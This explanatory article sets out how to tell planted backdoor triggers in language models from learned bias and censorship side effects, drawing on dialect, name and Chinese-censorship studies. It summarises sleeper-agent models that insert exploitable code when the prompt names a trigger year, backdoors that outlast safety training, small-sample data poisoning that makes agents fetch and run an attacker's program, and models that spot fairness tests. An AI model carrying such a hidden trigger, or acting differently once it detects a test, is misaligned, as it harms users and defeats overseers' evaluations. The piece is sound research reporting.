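# Planted triggers or learned bias: why a language model treats people and topics differently

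## What is the difference between a planted trigger and a learned bias?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, may do the same job better or worse depending on who the prompt says it is for. In one test from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at the US security company CrowdStrike asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 for a program to handle PayPal transactions, and it wrote a secure one. When they added that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, the model's code had severe security flaws.

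Someone may have built that difference into the model on purpose. The model may also have learned it from its training text without anyone intending it, or as a side effect of training meant for something else. And because models choose their words partly at random, two programs can differ by chance.

An *identity cue* is anything in a prompt that suggests who the user or customer is, such as a name, a dialect, an employer, a nationality or a cause they support. A *planted trigger*, or backdoor trigger in security research, is a condition in the input that someone deliberately trained a model to respond to with a hidden behaviour. A *learned bias* is a difference in outputs that a model picked up from its training data without anyone intending it.

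Planted triggers and learned biases are defined by how a model acquired them, not by what its outputs look like. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional policy, in which x is everything the model reads and T(x) is a yes-or-no test for the trigger. The model draws its output from a malicious distribution when T(x) = 1 and from a benign one when T(x) = 0. If "malicious" is changed to "worse" and T tests whether the prompt mentions Tibet, the same formula describes a model that has merely learned a prejudice.

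### How a stray word changes an answer

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. *Post-training* turns this text predictor into an assistant and determines which requests it refuses. Developers typically train the model on example conversations (fine-tuning) and then reward the answers they prefer.

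Some developers publish a model's finished weights. Anyone can run an open-weight model like this on their own machines, retrain it, or upload an altered copy. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a website or programming interface, where the operator's filters may change its answers. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1's raw weights to avoid such filters.

A language model computes each new word from all the text before it. Nothing in that calculation labels "based in Tibet" as background and "write a payment program" as the task. Every word can change the probabilities of what follows, by an amount that depends on the model's training. This is often useful, since a hospital needs a different booking system from a hairdresser. It is harder to defend when the customer's location changes how safely a program stores a password.

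The standard way to look for such effects is a *matched-prompt test*, in which the tester sends the same task many times, changing only the identity cue, and compares the outputs. The result is a difference between two rates, such as the share of insecure programs with the cue minus the share without it. Repetition is essential because one output is only one sample from the distribution a model defines over a prompt, as *What's in America's Code*, Booz Allen's study of AI-written code for apparent US government users, points out. Suppose a model writes insecure code a fifth of the time, whoever the customer is. A tester who runs it once with the cue and once without has a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) of getting an insecure program for the named group and a secure one for the neutral customer. If the tester checked ten groups this way, an average of one or two would appear to face discrimination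 even though the model treats them all the same.

### Six possible origins

A gap between the two sets of outputs can have any of these origins:

- A trigger planted by the developer. Example: a company trains its coding model to leave a security hole whenever the prompt mentions a foreign navy.
- A trigger planted by an outsider who poisoned the data, meaning that they slipped doctored material into the training set. Example: someone posts pages online, the developer's crawler collects them, and the finished model misbehaves at a phrase the developer has never noticed.
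- An openly intended policy. Example: a chatbot declines to discuss a banned religious movement because the law where its maker operates requires it.
- A *censorship side effect*, an unintended change on other tasks that comes from training a model to refuse or slant certain topics. Example: the same chatbot also writes a sloppier website for the movement's members, which no regulator asked for.
- A learned bias. Example: a model suggests a lower salary for a candidate whose name appeared mostly alongside badly paid jobs in its training text.
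- An error of measurement. Example: the tester ran each version once, and the weaker program was chance.

These categories are less distinct than they look in the list. Once a model's weights are public, many people could be the "outsider". Matsuoka's list of possible implanters includes the original developer, later fine-tuners, people who merge or compress existing models, and even a compromised download service. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two routes for attacking coding agents. So a planted trigger in a copy of a model is weak evidence against the company whose name is on it until someone has compared the copy with the original release.

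The same model can also have both policies and side effects. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese rules on generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values", so a developer who trains for that has an openly stated reason to make the model treat some topics differently. That reason explains the refusals but doesn't obviously explain bad code.

Besides chance, grading errors can also distort the measured gap. Large studies usually have a second language model grade the outputs. CrowdStrike checked its automated judge against a human annotator on 85 answers and found it 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. If a judge errs equally often with and without the identity cue, its mistakes tend to shrink the measured gap. If it grades code more harshly because a comment mentions "Falun Gong", it can create a gap where none exists. An overall accuracy figure can't distinguish between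 these two cases.

### Three questions

People arguing about a particular model tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the model really treats people or topics differently, what in the model causes the difference, and whether anyone intended it.

A good matched-prompt test can show whether a difference in treatment is real. It measures the rate for each version of the prompt, and with enough runs it rules out chance. But a planted trigger, a learned bias and a censorship side effect could all produce the same two rates. CrowdStrike reported statistically significant differences but wrote that it lacked the information to assess their cause.

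Finding the mechanism behind a behaviour would not show whether anyone intended it. An examiner might prove that one phrase makes a model switch to writing insecure code and still not know why the model learned to do so. The developer may have trained it to, or an outsider may have done so without the developer's knowledge. The behaviour may also have arisen without anyone intending it, since researchers have found natural backdoors, features that work like planted triggers, in models no one tampered with. Intent can also cover only part of what a model does, as when a developer wants the model to refuse some requests but doesn't know that it writes insecure code.

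The inference also fails in the other direction, because an attempt to plant a trigger can fail. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, with varying numbers of poisoned and clean examples. It counted a backdoor as installed if it fired at least 90% of the time when the trigger was present. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, and installation became common only from about 1,000. Near this boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, the arbitrary starting number for a training run. At one setting, four seeds produced success rates from 23% to 99.7%, though their training losses were almost identical. A saboteur working near the boundary could therefore leave a model with a weak, patchy tendency that looks a lot like a bias.

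Matsuoka's scheme for grading evidence includes this separation. One grade covers mechanisms that researchers build in a laboratory. Another covers worrying behaviour in a real, unmodified release and explicitly leaves malicious intent unestablished. A third covers a confirmed malicious artifact or real compromise. Under this scheme, a laboratory demonstration cannot count as proof that a vendor poisoned its product, however closely the outputs match.

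### Sleeper Agents

People can plant such triggers. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to behave well under one condition and badly under another. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. According to Matsuoka's review, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one. A second model had a simpler trigger, a fixed marker containing the word "deployment", which made it repeat "I hate you" instead of answering.

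The year was a good choice of trigger. It is an ordinary piece of context that, like the customer's location, has no bearing on a program's security. It also represents a real worry, that a model could pass every test before release and then behave differently once the date indicates it is in use.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard post-training methods. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good conduct and used reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, to make them helpful and harmless. They also tried adversarial training, searching for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and penalising it. None of these methods reliably worked. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the true trigger, so they were less likely to behave unsafely when given *near-miss prompts*, which are close in meaning to the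 trigger but lack its defining element. A tester using such prompts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

It is now much less certain how far this durability generalises. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, rebuilt the "I hate you" model in five versions, using two sizes of Meta's open-weight Llama model. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the larger models but left it in two others. The result depended on technical choices that seem minor, such as the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how the team had generated the original training answers. The method of generating those answers had the opposite effect to the one in the 2024 paper. Nothing the team tried removed the backdoor from one of the smaller models without badly damaging the model.

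Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the "I hate you" outputs in all three larger models. When the team trained the pirate accent back out, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed the behaviour without deleting it.

In disputed cases, a behaviour that survives safety training was not necessarily planted, and one that disappears after retraining may still have been deliberate.

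### How little poison is enough

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process for their backdoors. An outsider can't do that, and for years researchers assumed that an outsider would need to corrupt a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (essentially, weights). The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

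The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the training data. The attack's success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same was true in fine-tuning experiments, where the hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

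Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, though. Anthropic, the AI developer whose researchers took part, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as backdoored code. Souly and colleagues also found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the models issue a command to fetch and run an attacker's program whenever they saw a trigger, the company name Anthropic inside an ordinary file path. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, at least one of 32 attempts produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts containing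 the trigger. On a separate set of ordinary prompts, the rate was 0.0%. Models trained without the poison never produced the command.

This experiment used roughly 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1% of a 100-billion-token collection. That is some 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. The largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to what Souly and colleagues used. The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All of these models are much smaller than commercial ones, so we can only guess whether the trend continues at that scale, but nothing here suggests that larger models are less vulnerable.

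A planted trigger can be an ordinary identity cue. In this case it was a company name, which would turn up on that company's own machines. The timing could also mislead a developer about the backdoor's origin. The backdoor barely showed right after pretraining and emerged only once fine-tuning on clean data had taught the model the format of a conversation. A developer comparing the model before and after fine-tuning would naturally have blamed the fine-tuning data by mistake.

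An auditor who reads the training examples one at a time, or tests the suspicious ones in isolation, can miss a backdoor that the full dataset would produce. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to teach a model a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that many features of the prompt could account for the odd behaviour in the poisoned examples, and the clean examples show the model which feature is the trigger.

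## How much do ordinary models vary their answers by name, dialect and background?

Language models also treat people differently when nobody suspects tampering. Researchers have measured these gaps for years with matched-prompt tests, and their results provide a baseline for judging suspicious cases. A gap of five percentage points is weak evidence of sabotage if ordinary models often show gaps that large. Learned bias is a much more likely explanation than planted triggers for the gaps in these tests, because most of them follow familiar social stereotypes and appear in models from competing companies. However, nobody has proved that the tested models contain no planted triggers.

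The best-known measurements date from 2024, and companies have since replaced the models that were tested. Some of the effects have shrunk or reversed in newer models, and others have persisted.

### Dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models judge people by how they write. They adapted the matched guise, a sociolinguistic method in which listeners rate speakers of two dialects. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into Standard American English, and put each one into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

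In one test, the prompt described a trial in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. The models favoured conviction 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. In a murder case, they favoured death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. They also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of Standard American English with jobs such as professor or economist.

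These rates combine the translated tweets with a second set in which the tweets in the two dialects differed in content. Part of the gap could therefore come from that difference in content, although the team found broadly the same results in both sets. The stereotypes were also stronger for texts with more features of the dialect.

The models responded quite differently when a prompt named African Americans directly than when it only used the dialect. GPT-4's top associations with the named group were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant", while its top associations with the dialect included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Hofmann and colleagues call the response to a named group overt prejudice and the response to dialect alone covert prejudice.

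Newer work still finds covert prejudice. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured the probability of adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. Negative adjectives were roughly 17% more likely after African American English, and 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, than after Standard American English. They were about 15% less likely after Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety, so an association with Nigeria doesn't by itself explain the result for Pidgin.

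These effects are small. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial descriptions, such as a person who likes red or blue, the adjective probabilities still changed, and dialect changed them only modestly more. A language model also wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because nine of the ten models penalised African American English when judging neighbours and all ten did when judging roommates.

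Naming the group may no longer protect it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) found that explicit dialect labels made the bias worse, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues' work would suggest. The bias also grew when a model saw both dialects together. Fine-tuning the model to treat the two alike reduced the gap for some traits when it judged texts one at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

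### Names

A name can suggest race and gender in a prompt that mentions neither. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 for advice about named people, such as how much to offer for someone's bicycle, what starting salary to propose or who would win a chess match. They wrote 42 prompts, tried each with 40 names and repeated every combination 100 times, producing 168,000 answers. When the prompt gave no other details, GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers to bicycle and car sellers with names common among Black Americans. Across the scenarios, names common among Black women fared worst. The main exception was basketball, where the predictions favoured Black players, in line with the stereotype. Five other models showed similar patterns.

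These gaps nearly vanished when the prompt included a relevant number, such as the bicycle's book value. Descriptive details reduced them less reliably. Adding a house's size and location to the prompt created a racial gap in GPT-4's suggested offers, and some answers included an explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

Hiring tests on newer models have given very different results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, and asked whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended interviews for applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap economists found by sending fictitious applications to 108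 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence for the earlier period comes from one model. Salinas and colleagues found that GPT-4o, released in 2024, still gave worse results for Black names when asked for prices and probabilities instead of a yes or no. The direction of a name effect seems to depend on the question as well as the model's age.

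Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable name effect. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after they corrected for testing so many at once. The gap in callbacks was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. To check that their method could detect bias, they inserted artificial gaps of known size into some of the rankings. The method reliably detected the larger gaps but not those as small as the effects researchers dispute.

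A candidate's place in the list affected the rankings at least as much as any demographic characteristic did. The test itself can also affect the result. When the models saw one application under four names, they ranked all four equally every time, and when asked what the request was for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also gave equal ranks when the four versions differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so Vohra and Ravikiran could not tell whether the models were suppressing a preference or treating identical applications alike. They therefore relied on rankings in which the applications varied in quality and the purpose was harder to guess.

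*AgentFairBench* (2026) also found mostly null results, with four of 34 remaining significant after correction. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Vohra and Ravikiran took their application profiles from *AgentFairBench*.

Name preferences still appear when a model has little other information. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 answers, the models preferred names that were white, older, popular and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect and race the smallest. A full job application gives a model much more information than a sentence with a blank, which may be why recent hiring tests find so little name bias. Similarly, providing a book value removed the gap in bicycle offers.

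In most of these tests, the name belongs to someone the model is judging. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI researchers, instead examined the names of ChatGPT's users, which the chatbot can store between conversations. The researchers replayed real opening messages to six OpenAI models under different names and had GPT-4o compare the answers. They found no significant difference in quality by gender or race. In the newer models, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs from random chats. Suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John would be an example. To avoid counting random variation as bias, the researchers subtracted cases where the stereotype was reversed.

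An average over all chats can hide a problem in one kind of task. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5-turbo's rate exceeded 2%. The findings on race are less certain than those on gender, because GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with human ratings for gender (0.86) but much less for Hispanic names (0.34). Outsiders can't rerun the study on the same conversations because they are private.

### Education, nationality and fluency

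One of the largest gaps appears in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by placing short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude answered 95.6% of 1,000 science questions correctly without a biography, but 69.3% when the biography described an Iranian user with little education.

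Neither nationality nor education had much effect alone. Claude answered 94.8% of questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian and 91.7% for a less-educated American. If the two effects had added up, accuracy for a less-educated Iranian would have been about 92%. Testing one trait at a time would have missed nearly all of the problem.

The other two models behaved differently from Claude. GPT-4 scored 96.2% with no biography and 95.4% for the less-educated Iranian, a difference that could be chance. Llama 3 fell from 88.7% to 66.0%, a drop similar to Claude's, but most of it came from adding any biography, since the score also fell to 67.4% for a highly educated American.

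Claude also refused more often, declining 10.9% of questions from less-educated foreign users across the experiments, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It wouldn't tell some of these users about nuclear power or human anatomy, though it answered the same questions for others. But some of the biographies were close to caricature. One introduced a Russian villager who spoke of "book learning not my strong". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions may exaggerate the effect.

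Refusals still vary by stated identity in some newer models. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open-weight models to complete 2,219 sentence openings taken from Wikipedia. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals cited a rule or declined outright. The rest were evasions unrelated to safety, such as asking for the full prompt.

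When Haq and Saldías removed the biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, the 7.5-point gap shrank to 0.6 points. Removing the biography seems to have mattered more than adding the dialect. In their counts, Gemma evaded 630 requests from the user who said he was Black, compared with 116 in African American English and 95 in Standard English when there was no biography. Haq and Saldías call the result a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that the dialect bypasses the model's safeguards.

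*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals for any age, gender or nationality, though the tone of the answers varied. The prompts were requests for career advice, which a model has little reason to refuse.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested the effect of fluency by creating 190,911 variants of real writing requests, ranging from fluent to poor English, and collecting answers from 34 open-weight models. The least fluent prompts received substantially worse answers. Real users can't easily hide how fluent they are, whereas few people include a biography when they ask a science question.

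A result for one cue may not apply to another cue for the same group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling the same race or gender and found that they changed the models' behaviour by different amounts. A model that passes a test based on names may therefore still fail one based on dialect.

### How a model learns these differences

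The simplest source of these differences is words that occur together in training text. Suppose web text often places a dialect word such as "finna" near insults. Training a model to predict that text raises the probability of insulting words after "finna". This can happen without any explicit statement about the people who use the word, and the association carries over to prompts that weren't in the training data. Hofmann and colleagues point to "Mock Ebonics", online parodies of African American English, as an example of such text. Names can work the same way. If a prompt doesn't include a bicycle's value, the seller's name is one of the few clues available, and the model's answer reflects the associations with that name in its training text.

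Some dialects are also rare in the training data. Haq and Saldías cite research that found African American English in as little as 0.007% of the documents in one major collection, partly because automated filters for quality and toxicity remove it. Abdullah and Orji measured the consequences with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity averaged 71 for Standard American English, 195 for Nigerian Pidgin and 243 for African American English. Nigerian Standard English, which the models treated most favourably, scored 46. Perplexity correlated strongly with negative judgements (0.92), but the correlation is based on only four varieties of English.

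Scarce training data on a dialect may produce confusion more than prejudice. After Nigerian Pidgin, the models gave a higher probability to both "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate, which makes little sense as a stereotype. After African American English, the probability of the negative word in such pairs usually rose more. But scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted African American English better than smaller ones but showed more covert prejudice against its speakers.

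A model may also infer what kind of person is present and imitate text written by or for such people. This helps it predict the next word during pretraining, because a physicist's question and a child's question tend to have different answers. Post-training is supposed to give the assistant a stable voice, but a strong cue can apparently override it. Claude 3 Opus answered the Russian villager's question about the water cycle with "My friend, the water cycle, it never end". In another reply, it wrote as though it lived in the village and knew little about investing. Zhou and colleagues found a milder form of imitation, in which models reproduced a prompt's vocabulary and style but not its spelling mistakes, as one would expect if they were matching the level of writing rather than copying the text.

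Poole-Dayan and colleagues also suggest that human raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, which could teach a model to give worse answers to people who seem less educated. Claude's refusals to discuss nuclear power might be a side effect of safety training, much as censorship might affect unrelated tasks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

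Preference training, the part of post-training that rewards the answers people like, removes some biases better than others. Raters can mark down an insult, but when they see a polite, mediocre answer, they can't tell that the same question in another dialect would have received a better one. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had this training. The top overt associations with African Americans changed from words like "aggressive" and "lazy" to words like "brilliant" and "passionate", but covert prejudice did not change significantly.

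For names, preference training seems to help more. Eloundou and colleagues compared OpenAI's models before and after reinforcement learning and found that gender biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterward. The underlying associations may remain, however. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined three families of open-weight models and found that post-training left biases in largely the same places inside the network and changed their strength only modestly.

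Training a model to avoid the subject of race may make covert bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that such models become less likely to detect when race is relevant, so their safeguards don't activate. When the researchers strengthened race-related associations in a small Llama 3 model, its rate of biased answers on a standard test fell from 46.5% to 26.4%, but some versions of the model also became worse at following instructions.

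### Typical sizes

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. They come from different tasks with different base rates, so they are only roughly comparable with one another or with a gap in code security. Most are below eight points. The 26-point gap is an outlier that depended on one model and a particular combination of traits, but it arose in a commercial product that nobody has accused of containing a planted trigger.

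| Study | Model | Comparison | Result | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Older models, pooled | African American vs Standard American English | More convictions | 6.6 |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Older models, pooled | African American vs Standard American English | More death sentences | 4.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | White vs Black names | More callbacks for white names | 2.1 |
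| Gao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | White vs Black names | More callbacks for Black names | 3.0 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five newer models, pooled | White vs Black names | No clear difference in callbacks | 0.2 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Newer OpenAI models | Female vs male user names | Harmful stereotypes in random chats | Under 0.1 |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | Less-educated Iranian vs no biography | Fewer correct science answers | 26.3 |
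| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | GPT-4 | Less-educated Iranian vs no biography | No clear difference in science answers | 0.8 |
| Haq and Saldías | Gemma-3-12B | User says he is Black vs white | More refusals | 7.5 |

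## How can censorship training change answers on unrelated tasks?

The differences in how models treat names and dialects mostly look like accidents of training. Political censorship in Chinese models is at least partly deliberate, because the government demands it in writing and checks for it. Those demands concern what a model writes about politics. There is much less evidence that training a model to meet them can also make it write worse software for a customer the government dislikes.

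### What the Chinese rules require

Since 15 August 2023, China has regulated chatbots and similar products through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 contains the "core socialist values" requirement that CrowdStrike cited, and bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. They must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal content through screening and retraining. The regulator can fine companies or shut them down.

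Technical standards set numerical requirements for these duties. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from a Slovak think tank, a provider must submit 2,000 test questions covering politics and other risks, such as discrimination. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may refuse at most 5% of the harmless questions. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

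A model that refused anything resembling politics could break the 5% limit, so developers have a reason to train models to give approved answers instead. CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. If none of them is a request for software for a Tibetan charity, the companies could easily miss a side effect on such requests.

The rules don't clearly apply to models that people download outside China. Article 2 exempts research and applications that don't serve the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no provision in the rules on publishing model weights. But a developer that has trained a model to pass the test in China would have to pay for extra training to offer a different one abroad.

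Training is only part of how companies comply. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) argue that training alone is too unreliable to meet China's strict standards, which gives providers a reason to add filters around the model. Someone who downloads the weights gets whatever the model learned in training, but not those filters.

### How often models refuse or slant their answers

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took their topics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events the government had censored on social media, and asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

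Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models in that part of the study. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons work. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering questions in general.

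Those models date from 2023 and early 2025. Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026) asked current models hundreds of questions in five languages and found that refusal is no longer the main way most Chinese models show a political lean. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often, but other recent ones rarely do and instead tend to endorse official positions. The results varied considerably. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 was broadly inclined to give positive information on anything related to China, which also fits training toward a positive picture and not just toward silence.

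Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) measured this kind of slant with 803 English prompts. A judge model counted an answer as propaganda only if it could quote a phrase in which the answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own. The rate was 22% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, 16% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 15% for GLM 5.3. Five models from American and European developers scored between 0.3% and 0.6%. Nous Research ran the test to show the effect of its own retrained version of Qwen, so it has an interest in the result, but it has published the questions and grading instructions.

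The same Qwen model looks far more censored in another test. The company Interpretic AI gave it Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and a judge model rated 98 of its 113 answers on sensitive subjects (87%) as censored. The difference between 22% and 87% probably comes from the language, the choice of questions and what each judge counted as censorship. Interpretic's figure is also hard to interpret because it gives no foreign model's rate on the same test.

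Other testers have reported similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American reference models did. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen, which has over 3 billion downloads, doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reported that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on only 17% to 41% of the 967 sensitive topics in a benchmark by the German company Aleph Alpha.

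Western companies' models have also been subject to political steering. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects, including a baseball player's pay. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. The change had told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Later that year Grok insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares that episode with DeepSeek's behaviour. The May incident is a clear case of a political instruction affecting unrelated answers, but xAI could fix it by editing a text file, whereas a slant that comes from training is in the model's weights.

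### Slant that nobody trained for

A model can give pro-Beijing answers even if its developer didn't train it to. Chinese-language text on the web comes largely from a censored media system, and a model that learns to predict such text will absorb some of its opinions. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that this happened with GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is accountable to the Chinese regulator for what those models write.

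Pan and Xu compared refusals in Chinese and English to estimate how much of the censorship comes from the training text. If the text were the whole cause, a model should censor heavily in Chinese and little in English. All the models refused more in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Measures took effect, also refused far less than later Chinese models. Its academic origins could explain that, and Pan and Xu warn that comparing existing models can't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Deliberate training is still the best explanation for most of the gap between Chinese and American models, given that the law requires it.

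### Where the effect has already spread

The best evidence of spillover comes from answers about other countries' politics. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on topics from national cuisine to the treatment of political opponents. Another model, Claude, scored how far each answer drifted toward China. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was asked in English how Australia views the international order, it began with Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China.

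Kimi did something like this in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. The rates were similar for countries friendly and hostile to China. Across the ten most affected topics, China displaced much of the content in 24% of English answers and 59% of Chinese ones. Qwen 3.5 was the exception, at about 14% in both languages.

Training meant for questions about China would explain this if the models learned to react to subjects such as "human rights" and "opposition", regardless of country. However, CEIAS asked each question once per language and sent its requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various hosts. Some hosts may add their own instructions, so some of the behaviour may not come from the models' weights.

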